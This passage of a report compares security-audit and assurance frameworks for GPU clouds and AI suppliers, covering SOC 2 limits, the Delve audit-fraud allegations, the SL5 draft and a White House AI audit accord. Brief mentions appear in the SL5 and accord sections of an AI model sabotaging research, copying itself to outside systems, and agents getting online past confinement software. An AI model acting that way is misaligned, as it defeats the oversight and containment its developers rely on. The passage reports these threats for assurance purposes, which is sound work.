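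The report also lists controls that customers must operate themselves. For instance, if a provider's controls assume that tenants update their own notebook machines, a clean report offers no assurance about tenants that don't.

### Supplier controls in other frameworks

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. The current edition dates from 2022, with a small amendment in 2024. Five controls in its Annex A deal with suppliers:

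- 5.19 covers supplier risks in general.
- 5.20 covers security terms in supplier contracts.
- 5.21 covers the supply chain for technology products and services, including sub-tier suppliers.
- 5.22 covers monitoring suppliers and handling changes to their services.
- 5.23 covers cloud services that the company itself uses, such as rented GPUs.

A companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002, suggests ways to carry out these controls. For control 5.21, it suggests checking that components are genuine and unaltered. Buyers of GPU servers need this check, but it is not compulsory. An ISO certificate is also much less informative than a SOC 2 report because it gives the scope of the management system but not the tests. The Statement of Applicability is worth requesting because it lists the controls the company uses and justifies leaving out the others.

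FedRAMP is more specific. Its Revision 5 baselines take their supply-chain (SR) controls from NIST's general catalogue, and the certification level determines which apply.

| Control | Subject | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| SR-2, SR-3 | A supply-chain risk plan and the processes to carry it out | Low, Moderate and High |
| SR-8 | Agreements that suppliers will report compromises | Low, Moderate and High |
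| SR-10, SR-11 | Inspecting components and detecting counterfeits | Low, Moderate and High |
| SR-6 | Reviews of suppliers | Moderate and High |
| SR-9 | Protection against tampering | High |
| SR-4 | Records of where components came from | None of the three |

Control SR-4 would require a provider to keep custody records for its GPUs, but no baseline includes it. FedRAMP's newer route, 20x, relies more on automated evidence of broad security outcomes, so a provider that uses it may not have a separate entry for each SR control.

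The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, publishes the Cloud Controls Matrix, now in version 4. One of its 17 areas covers supply chains and requires providers to keep an inventory of their supply-chain relationships and periodically review the risks. Another control requires them to separate tenants from each other. The Alliance also runs a public register of providers. Outside auditors have checked some entries, but others are only the provider's own statements, even though the form is long and detailed.

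Germany's C5 catalogue comes from the BSI, the federal cybersecurity office. As with SOC 2, auditors issue Type 1 and Type 2 reports on it. The 2020 edition requires a directory of suppliers and a risk assessment for each. It also requires strict separation of customers' data on shared machines and of their traffic on shared networks. These separation requirements relate more closely to the failures researchers have found at GPU clouds than anything in CC9.2 does. The BSI circulated a draft revision in 2025 that added containers and confidential computing, so readers should check which edition a report uses.

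### One GPU server in a SOC 2 report

Providers share full SOC 2 reports only with customers and others who sign a confidentiality agreement. The large ones also publish a SOC 3 report, which has the auditor's opinion and an outline of the system but no test results. AWS publishes a list of the services its reports cover, with exceptions noted. In 2025 the entry for SageMaker, AWS's managed ML platform, excluded Studio Lab, its free notebook service, and the outside workers who label customers' data. A customer who knew only that SageMaker had a SOC 2 report could easily have assumed that it covered both.

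A public outline like this doesn't show how an auditor treats a single server, so the following table reconstructs that treatment for one server in the hypothetical 1,000-server cluster. It is based on the criteria and on how auditors usually test them, and actual reports will differ.

| Part | Where it would appear | What the auditor would probably check | What would probably go untested |
|---|---|---|---|
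| Server maker | The provider's vendor list | That someone reviewed the vendor this year | Which parts are in the server |
| BMC and other firmware | Infrastructure, perhaps in one general sentence | Who can log in to the management network | Whether the firmware is genuine and free of known flaws |
| GPU driver | Software | Approved changes, and reports from a vulnerability scanner | Whether the scanner recognises GPU drivers |
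| Container toolkit | Software, or nowhere | The same records | Whether a container can escape |
| Separation between tenants | Access and network controls | Designs, settings and a summary of a penetration test | An attack from one tenant's account on another |
| Model that the provider runs | A service on the covered list | Who can read or replace the weights | How the model was trained and how it behaves |
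| Model that its developer runs | A carved-out subservice organisation | That the provider read the developer's report | The developer's machines |

Nearly everything in the cluster is formally in scope, but the auditor examines most of it through records of what the provider's staff did. The process doesn't require anyone to connect to a server and check which version of the toolkit it runs. SOC 2 doesn't require a penetration test either. Many companies list one as a control, and the auditor then checks that the test took place and that staff dealt with its findings, but doesn't repeat it.

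### Five possible gaps

Critics of these audits make several complaints at once, and they don't all hold up equally well.

The standard audit frameworks have criteria that apply to most AI infrastructure. SOC 2's criteria for vendors, access, malicious software, new vulnerabilities and system changes together cover a BMC or a GPU driver as well as they cover a database. The frameworks do lack criteria for model files. For example, no SOC 2 security criterion deals directly with poisoned training data. The AICPA is addressing AI separately. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that in October the AICPA joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company in offering an assurance certification for AI systems and agents.

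The more serious problem is that a criterion can also be too general to be of much use. One provider might meet CC9.2 with a yearly questionnaire to its server maker and another with a S.A.F.E. review of every firmware release, and both would get a clean result. The accounting firm AAFCPAs warns in *SOC Reports* (2026) that broadly written controls are easy to pass and give little assurance.

Audits can also miss risks in access controls. When Nanos and colleagues tested GPU clouds for SemiAnalysis in 2026, one provider confirmed that its own infrastructure key could log in to every machine in the cluster without a password. SOC 2 includes criteria that cover such a key. But if the provider's control is "managers approve requests for administrator access", an auditor can check 25 approved requests without finding the key, because nobody had to request it.

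Readers can usually tell whether a component falls outside the audit boundary by checking the report's service list, system description and names of carved-out suppliers. A supplier that the company has forgotten is harder to notice, because the auditor chooses which vendors to examine from the company's vendor list. An unrecorded tool like the Context.ai application at Vercel would probably never come up.

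Samples are small, but the size is often not the main difficulty. Auditors commonly test about 25 instances of a control that operates daily. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 servers missed a toolkit update and the auditor looks at 25 servers at random. The chance that all 25 have the update is about

(1 − 0.02)^25 ≈ 60%

So the auditor would more likely than not miss the problem. If 100 servers had missed the update, the chance of missing it would fall to about 7%, which is reasonable for a test meant to find widespread failures. However, many auditors would sample change records instead of servers. A missed update leaves no change record, so the auditor has to sample from a list of servers to find it. Sampling 250 change records would work no better than sampling 25.

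GPU software changes quickly enough to make audit reports out of date. For example, an auditor issues a Type 2 report in December 2025 for the year to 30 September. A customer who relies on it in August 2026 is using evidence that is 10 to 22 months old. The auditor could have tested how the provider handled the toolkit flaw of July 2025, but not the next one, which became public in July 2026. Companies often cover the time since the audit period with a "bridge letter", in which management states that nothing important has changed. Even when the audit is recent, this letter is only the supplier's own statement.

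### The case for general criteria

The AICPA and other standard-setters deliberately write general criteria. SOC 2 has to apply to both payroll companies and GPU clouds, and a criterion that named specific products would become outdated. If one had required Nvidia Container Toolkit 1.16.2 in October 2024, auditors would have approved a version with an incomplete fix. Providers might also have stopped at that version, because upgrading further would not have improved their audit results.

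An audit against general criteria can still be detailed. The provider has to identify the risks to its own system, and an auditor who understands GPU clouds can object if its controls ignore container escapes. If the provider writes a control such as "we verify each GPU's attestation report before assigning the server to a new tenant", the auditor will test it. Some companies add the requirements of a second framework to their SOC 2 report for the same reason.

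This is a good defence of the criteria, but it makes a report's value depend heavily on the company's ambition and the auditor's knowledge. A company has a reason to write controls it knows it can pass. Customers can counter this by asking for particular controls in next year's report. A hyperscaler renting thousands of GPUs can probably get them, but a startup renting eight probably can't.

### The dispute over Delve

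In 2026 many AI companies had reason to doubt whether anyone had properly audited their suppliers. Delve, a startup founded in 2023, sold software that promised to get companies through SOC 2 and similar audits in days. It had been through the startup accelerator Y Combinator, and The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) puts its valuation at $300 million.

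In March an anonymous customer accused Delve of faking the work. DeepDelver (2026) describes a leak of customers' audit reports through a publicly accessible spreadsheet. Its main allegations are that Delve gave customers ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place; that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself; and that the audit firms, most often Accorp or Gradient, signed them without independent checks.

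Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post from another compliance company, reports that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports used the same template. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the allegations include conclusions written before the audit period ended and controls marked as effective with no evidence of access reviews or logging.

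Delve denies the claims. It says it doesn't issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, and that the supposedly fake evidence consisted of standard templates. Accorp has publicly denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the blog Development Corporate.

The shared wording is weak evidence by itself, because honest auditors use templates too. Captain Compliance also describes the leaked reports as drafts, which may contain text that the auditor means to replace. Test results that were complete before the customer had submitted anything to test would be much harder to explain, if that allegation is true. DeepDelver's account of being a customer is detailed, but it is one side of a commercial dispute. DeepDelver also admits that their own company knowingly adopted inaccurate security policies because it had no time to rewrite them.

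The price should have made a careful buyer suspicious. Delve first quoted DeepDelver $15,000, and DeepDelver eventually paid $6,000 for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if Delve had spent all $6,000 on the penetration test, that would have been $30 an hour. DeepDelver says the company only ever got a vulnerability scan.

Two of Delve's customers had already been involved in attacks on other companies. The gateway maker LiteLLM had obtained two certifications through Delve. AllMind's *Popular AI gateway startup LiteLLM ditches controversial startup Delve* reports that after the March 2026 malware attack, LiteLLM decided to redo them with Delve's competitor Vanta and hire its own independent auditor. TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* reports that Context AI, through which an attacker reached Vercel, confirmed that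 it had also been a Delve customer and was having new examinations done. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* names the AI companies Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x among the customers that left Delve.

Nobody has shown that a better audit would have prevented either attack. A competent auditor might well have approved of LiteLLM's use of the Trivy scanner, and Vercel was breached even though it advertises a SOC 2 Type 2 report. The second attack on LiteLLM came in October, after the company had left Delve. An audit could more plausibly have caught the problem in that case, because a test of how staff revoked leaked keys might have found the one that still worked.

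### What the accountants did

The AICPA was worried about quick audits before the Delve story broke. In February, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* described dozens of software vendors promising SOC 2 in weeks or even hours, and small audit firms signing large numbers of reports for them. The magazine belongs to the AICPA, whose members lose business to cheap audits, but its complaint is specific enough to check. One auditor says any five reports from such a firm are identical except for the client's logo.

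The AICPA later posted a notice on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it was looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor. The notice gives no findings. The AICPA can discipline its own members and refer unlicensed auditors to the state boards that license accountants.

The more practical change concerns peer review, in which accountants periodically inspect each other's firms. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains an alert that the AICPA issued to reviewers in May 2026. Looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough, because templated work can look normal until it is compared with another file. If a firm's timetables seem unreasonably short, reviewers should consider comparing several files, often about five, from different partners. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests suggest that the firm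 has not followed professional standards. The AICPA also planned, from 1 June, to contact review leaders early to help them choose files.

A large cloud provider can run much the same comparison. It may already have reports on dozens of suppliers, including several from the same audit firm. If the firm's report on a GPU cloud lists the same risks and tests as its report on a payroll service, the firm may not have tailored either audit to the service. The provider can also look up the auditor's licence and peer-review results, and count how many tests consisted only of asking staff. KPMG points out that when an auditor turns out not to have been independent, the audited company is left with a report that nobody believes.

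Pawlicki says most service companies hire credible auditors and do this properly. She is probably right, but she represents the profession, and nobody has published a reliable count of bad reports.

### Bad audits and weak standards

If true, the Delve allegations would be evidence that auditors broke existing rules, not that SOC 2 is worthless, as is sometimes claimed. The rules already forbid an auditor to sign conclusions that someone else wrote in advance, and adding a criterion about GPUs would not prevent this kind of violation.

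| Failure | Would a careful audit under existing criteria find it? | Would a more specific criterion help? |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusions written before the evidence, as alleged against Delve | Yes, if the auditor is independent | No |
| Two-year-old software on a shared Kubernetes cluster | Very probably | A little |
| Default InfiniBand group left active | Only if the auditor knows InfiniBand | Yes |
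| Nvidia's incomplete toolkit fix in September 2024 | No, since nobody had yet discovered the problem | No |
| Model trained on poisoned data | No | Only if someone also has a reliable test for it |

The InfiniBand case is the best argument for changing a standard. An auditor who compared the network design with the settings for the tenant's private group would have been satisfied. A criterion requiring a scan of the high-speed network from inside a tenant's account would have exposed the mistake in minutes, and it could apply to any vendor's network equipment.

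### Did the failing providers hold certificates?

The public part of SemiAnalysis's research doesn't show whether the GPU clouds that failed its isolation tests had clean audit reports at the time. It doesn't discuss certificates or name the providers with the worst failures.

Some of the providers with isolation failures probably had a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. SemiAnalysis treated either one as a basic expectation in its first ratings, in 2025, so providers that wanted a good rating had a strong reason to get one. But this doesn't show that any particular provider with an isolation failure had one, or that it covered the cluster being tested.

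The named cases don't help much more. Azure holds nearly every certificate in this section, but its outdated Nvidia driver was a case of late patching, and the testers reported no access to another Azure customer. Hugging Face is a more useful case because Wiz found a flaw in its Spaces service in 2024. Its documentation describes the company as SOC 2 Type 2 certified, but doesn't establish whether the audit covered Spaces when Wiz tested it.

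SemiAnalysis could answer the question without naming anyone. For each failure, it would need to publish whether the provider had a current audit report, what type it was, and whether the report's system description included the failed cluster.

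## Assessment frameworks written for AI systems

An auditor can approve a GPU cloud's controls without checking any container toolkits. Several organisations have written frameworks specifically for AI systems, and a provider might look to them for the checks such an audit omits.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is the oldest of the six frameworks covered here. The Cloud Security Alliance has extended its Cloud Controls Matrix into an AI Controls Matrix. NIST is developing a set of control overlays and a Cyber AI Profile. The Coalition for Secure AI offers guidance on the AI supply chain, and a non-profit called the SL5 Task Force has drafted a standard for protecting the most valuable model weights. All six are voluntary, although a customer can make any of them binding by writing it into a contract.

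| Framework | Version | Who checks | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | First edition, December 2023 | An outside certification body | Policies, records and a list of the controls in use |
| AI Controls Matrix | First released July 2025 | The provider, or an outsider for a higher level | Answers to a questionnaire |
| NIST overlays | Outline, January 2026 | Nobody yet | Depends on the control |
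| Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Nobody; it is a planning guide | The organisation's own plan |
| Coalition guidance | 1.0, June 2025 | Whoever adopts it | Signatures, hashes and records of origin |
| SL5 | Draft 0.1, March 2026 | Mostly undecided | Hardware tests, inspections and supplier records |

### The two with a certificate or a register

ISO/IEC 42001 works much like ISO/IEC 27001, but it covers the responsible use of AI, including harm to people as well as security. Control A.10.3 requires an organisation to have a process for ensuring that suppliers' products and services fit its approach to responsible AI. A.10.2 requires the organisation to divide responsibilities among itself, its suppliers and its customers, and A.4.5 requires it to document its computing resources.

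A provider could probably meet A.4.5 with an accurate list of its GPU servers, because the control doesn't require firmware versions or proof that the firmware is genuine. As with SOC 2, the result depends on what the provider has decided to check.

The AI Controls Matrix is more detailed. Its first release had 243 control objectives in 18 areas, including a new area for model security. It also assigns controls to different parties, such as the cloud provider, the model's developer and the company that builds the application. This is useful for a managed platform, where each party may assume that another is scanning the model files.

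A companion questionnaire restates the controls as questions, and providers can publish their answers in an AI section of the Alliance's register. When the Alliance set up this section in 2025, the basic level required only the provider's own answers, while the higher level also required an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. An assessor should therefore note both the level and the date of an entry.

### NIST's unfinished documents

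An overlay is a set of additions and changes to an existing list of controls, in this case NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53. In January, NIST (2026) published an outline for a series of five reports and planned to release drafts of the first two by the end of June. In October, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still had the January outline for download. Only the name had changed recently, because a September executive order requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

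The project covers five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. None is for a company that rents out GPUs. A provider that trains its own models could use the developer overlay. For that overlay, NIST plans to link the catalogue's controls to its existing advice on secure model development.

The January outline covers predictive AI and gives two examples, forecasting when equipment needs maintenance and screening job applicants. In both, the model may run on the organisation's own hardware or with a cloud provider. NIST proposes two controls from the catalogue's supply-chain family, SR-4 on records of origin and SR-11 on genuine components. SR-4 would matter more to a GPU cloud because no FedRAMP baseline includes it, so a customer that adopted the overlay might ask the provider for records that FedRAMP certification did not require.

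So far, SR-4 is listed only by name. The entry for AC-6, on access rights, gives a better idea of what the finished overlays may look like. Under AC-6, the organisation should give users, services, models and pipelines only the permissions they need. The training jobs in Google's Vertex AI should have been restricted in this way.

The outline also assumes that the organisation already follows NIST's moderate baseline, including control SR-6 on supplier reviews. This avoids repeating hundreds of existing controls, but the overlay will look sparse on its own. NIST won't require anyone to use the finished overlay.

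The Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used list of security outcomes, to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and resisting AI-assisted attacks (SiliconANGLE, 2025). According to National Law Review, the draft gives each outcome a priority from 1 to 3 and states that "standard cybersecurity practices apply" where AI changes nothing. It also recommends that organisations keep inventories of their models and agents. A provider can use the profile to decide what to work on first, but not to show customers that it has passed an assessment.

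### What the Coalition asks for

The Coalition for Secure AI divides the AI supply chain into data, models, applications and infrastructure. Its advice is most specific about training. Every code dependency should have a fixed version and a verified hash. Developers should sign each checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model) and verify the signature before training continues. They should also protect the record of how much training data came from each source, because someone who changes the proportions can bias the model without altering any documents.

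A provider could build these checks into its managed training service. For example, when a job restarts after a server failure, the service could reject a checkpoint whose signature doesn't match.

The guidance also warns that compiled software for accelerators may contain malicious code, and that a compromised vector database, which stores documents for a model to search, might leak one tenant's data to another. The guidance has no numbered controls or certificate, so two providers that say they follow it may have done quite different things.

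### How the SL5 draft works

SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest level in a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND on model weights. Thiergart and colleagues want AI labs to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and the draft focuses on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. A web copy marked as updated on 4 June 2026 lists 43 controls in 10 families.

The assumed attacker is a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable states. It has the equivalent of 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge, several years to work, up to $1 billion, and access the state has built up over decades. The draft also counts an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself to an outside system as a kind of insider, though this version has no measures specific to that threat.

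Like NIST's planned documents, SL5 is an overlay on SP 800-53. Thiergart and colleagues chose this form because high-security organisations already use the catalogue, and because an overlay shows only what is new. The drawback is that meeting all 43 controls would not be enough to reach SL5, because an organisation would also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. The detailed mapping to those baselines is still to come.

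These are the main controls on suppliers:

| Control | What the buyer must do |
|---|---|
| SA-4 | Put the accelerator's security features into the purchase contract |
| SA-21 | Screen suppliers' developers who work on critical components |
| SR-3(3) | Have suppliers pass security terms down to their own suppliers, and check fourth- and fifth-party suppliers |
| SR-5(2) | Test a sample of accelerators before accepting them |
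| SR-6 | Assess all suppliers continuously against the same criteria |
| SR-9 | Protect accelerators against tampering wherever they hold readable data |
| SR-13 | List each direct supplier, its products, the systems that use them and how critical they are |

Most of SL5's supplier controls, including SR-6 and SR-13, consist mainly of instructions to apply the guidance by Boyens and colleagues. SL5's additions to that guidance mostly concern accelerators.

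According to the draft, current accelerators fall short because Blackwell depends on the main processor and there is no defence against composition attacks, in which an attacker combines several permitted operations to extract data. One possible solution is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that removes the main processor from the trusted parts of the system. Another is to run only large, fixed GPU programs that have been checked both alone and in combination.

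The second solution doesn't need the chip vendor's help, but a GPU cloud could hardly use it, because its tenants rent GPUs to run their own programs.

The draft also questions whether private companies can vet staff well enough, and it describes the best methods of detecting poisoned training data as insufficient against skilled attackers. It lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit secure buildings, so a hyperscaler renting space in one would also need an outside check.

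### SL5 in an ordinary GPU cloud

An ordinary GPU cloud could not meet SL5 and stay in business, because control SC-7 prohibits connections from the protected network to any outside network, and tenants need such a connection to reach their GPUs.

The limit on outgoing data shows the difference clearly. SL5 wants hardware that caps how fast anything can leave the enclave where the weights are, so that even an undetected thief would take too long. The draft doesn't give a number. Suppose that a model's weights total 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At one megabit per second, they would take 16 million seconds to leave:

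16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 16,000,000 seconds ≈ 185 days

At 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed for a server, they would leave in about 27 minutes.

A lab that uses its model mainly for internal research might manage with the slow connection. If an average answer takes 4 kilobytes, the connection can carry about 31 answers per second. In the hypothetical cluster, though, 300 tenants would share that capacity, so each would get one answer about every ten seconds. A tenant who had trained a 2-terabyte model would need half a year to download it.

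Some of SL5's other requirements are commercially impractical. A neocloud is unlikely to persuade Nvidia to let it screen the engineers who write GPU firmware. Shielding racks against spies who read electromagnetic emissions would add cost for protection that few tenants need.

Parts of the draft suit an ordinary provider. The supplier list in SR-13 and the acceptance tests in SR-5(2) are useful against much weaker attackers and don't interfere with tenants. A provider can also use the accelerator requirements as a list of questions for its GPU vendor, even if the vendor answers "no" to several of them.

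The full standard makes more sense for a building that a provider runs for a single AI lab. It also matters to providers other than hyperscalers. The draft acknowledges a contribution from the security chief of Fluidstack, a neocloud that agreed in 2025 to build data centres for Anthropic. A provider in that position should find out early whether its customer wants SL5, because shielding is hard to add to a finished building.

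### The six frameworks compared

In this grid, "specific" means that a framework names the component or includes a requirement clearly written for it. "General" means that an assessor could reasonably apply a broader requirement to the component. The grades are judgements, and those for the NIST documents could change with the next drafts.

| Framework | GPU and firmware | Driver and container runtime | Packages and models | Managed platform | Sub-tier suppliers |
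|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | General: A.4.5 | General: A.4.4 | General: A.4.4, A.7.5 | General: A.10.2 | General: A.10.3 |
| AI Controls Matrix | General: DCS | General: IVS, TVM | Specific: MDS | Specific: IVS | Specific: STA |
| NIST overlays | General: SI-7, SR-11 | General: SC-39 | General: SR-4 | Specific: AC-6 | General: SR-6 |
| Cyber AI Profile | General: ID.RA-09 | General: PR.PS-02 | Specific: ID.AM | General: ID.AM-04 | General: GV.SC |
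| Coalition guidance | General: 3.2.4 | General: 2.1 | Specific: 2.1 | Specific: 2.2 | General: 2.1 |
| SL5 | Specific: SA-4, SR-5(2), SR-9 | General: CM-7(5) | General: CM-7(5), SI-7(15) | Nothing | Specific: SR-3(3) |

Each of the matrix's codes stands for a whole area: data-centre security (DCS), infrastructure (IVS), vulnerabilities (TVM), model security (MDS) and the supply chain (STA). The Profile's codes come from the Cybersecurity Framework, and the Coalition's numbers refer to sections of its guidance.

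The driver and container column is the weakest, although several of the worst failures at GPU clouds began in drivers or containers. SC-39, for instance, requires a system to keep running programs separate. An assessor could use it to ask about container escapes, but it doesn't require anyone to attempt one. SL5's rule that only authorised software may run would have allowed a vulnerable version of Nvidia's container toolkit, because the toolkit is authorised.

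Only SL5 has a specific entry for GPUs and firmware, but it is also the only framework that does not cover managed platforms open to outside customers.

For full coverage, a provider would have to combine frameworks and still write its own requirement for drivers and containers. It could take model security and tenant separation from the AI Controls Matrix and hardware tests from SL5, then add the two-account isolation test and a deadline for toolkit updates.

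### Certificates and their effect

AWS announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024 that covered four services, including Bedrock, but not the rental of GPU machines. Microsoft, Google Cloud and Anthropic have also announced certificates. Customers need to check each certificate's scope, as with a SOC 2 report.

The two NIST documents and the Coalition's guidance do not offer certification, and the SL5 draft is still at version 0.1. A supplier's claim to be "aligned" with one of them is self-declared, so the provider should ask which controls the supplier has adopted and who checked them.

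A count of certificates wouldn't show whether they improve security. Companies that certify early may already have been more careful, so they could have fewer breaches even if the standard changed nothing. A fairer test would follow the same providers before and after certification and measure, for example, how many days they take to install a toolkit fix. It would also need to compare them with similar uncertified providers, since patching may be getting faster everywhere.

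### Paperwork and shared evidence

Many of these frameworks share requirements. A provider could need its supplier list for SR-13 in SL5, GV.SC in the Cybersecurity Framework, the supply-chain area of the AI Controls Matrix and A.10.3 in ISO/IEC 42001. If four customers each choose a different framework, an engineer may spend a week rewriting that list instead of patching servers. Small providers suffer most because the same few people do both the paperwork and the patching.

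Publishers try to reduce this work with mappings, which are tables that match one framework's controls to another's. The Cloud Security Alliance maps its matrix to ISO/IEC 42001, among others. Overlays also help, since an organisation that already follows SP 800-53 only has to deal with the differences.

*Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a joint offering from the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents that includes quarterly technical tests. Desai's firm sells AI audits, so Desai has a commercial interest in praising the offering. Still, quarterly retests would address a weakness of annual reports.

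Mappings save the most work when two controls require the same evidence. A mapping could reasonably link A.10.3 to SR-5(2), since both concern what a supplier delivers. But a written purchasing process might satisfy the first, while the second requires test results showing that a GPU's memory isolation blocks access by the host. A provider that treated the two as equivalent would reduce its paperwork but leave the isolation untested.

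Organising the records by evidence is better than organising them by framework. A network scan from a tenant's account can have one entry listing its date, the machines it covered and the result, and that entry can support every control on separation. When the scan is out of date, the provider can see at once which of its answers no longer hold.

### Audits under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six US companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI. The accord calls for outside audits, but its terms, as reported, don't mention suppliers.

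Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. The company sets up controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. It should also ensure that its models don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
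4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the response.

The outside auditor therefore examines the model's behaviour and how the company monitors it, and could finish that work without checking who wrote the firmware in the company's GPU servers.

One likely way for an audit to cover suppliers is through the software that confines a model during testing. The auditor has to examine this software to judge whether the model can break out, and other companies make much of it. For example, OpenAI's agents got online through Artifactory, a commercial product. A thorough auditor would ask about such products to learn whether the model can get out, but might never look at how the company chose the supplier.

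Nvidia signed the accord, which applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models. Nvidia also makes models, but an audit of them would give a cloud provider no information about Nvidia's drivers or container toolkit.

Google is the only one of the three big hyperscalers that signed the accord. Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

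*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company later agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor may therefore start work before the company has settled its standards. The commitments are voluntary, and there is no deadline for finishing the audits.

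Desai criticises the accord for not defining who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm, Schellman, stands to gain from rules that favour accredited firms, but the dispute over Delve shows why the criticism is fair. One company could hire a demanding auditor and another could hire a firm that had helped to design its controls, and both would keep the accord's promise.

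The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could still be extended to cover suppliers. Until they are, a cloud provider that buys from one of the six, or hosts its models, should ask what the audit covers before accepting it as evidence. If the audit covers only the model, the provider has to assess the supplier's releases, credentials and hosting companies separately.
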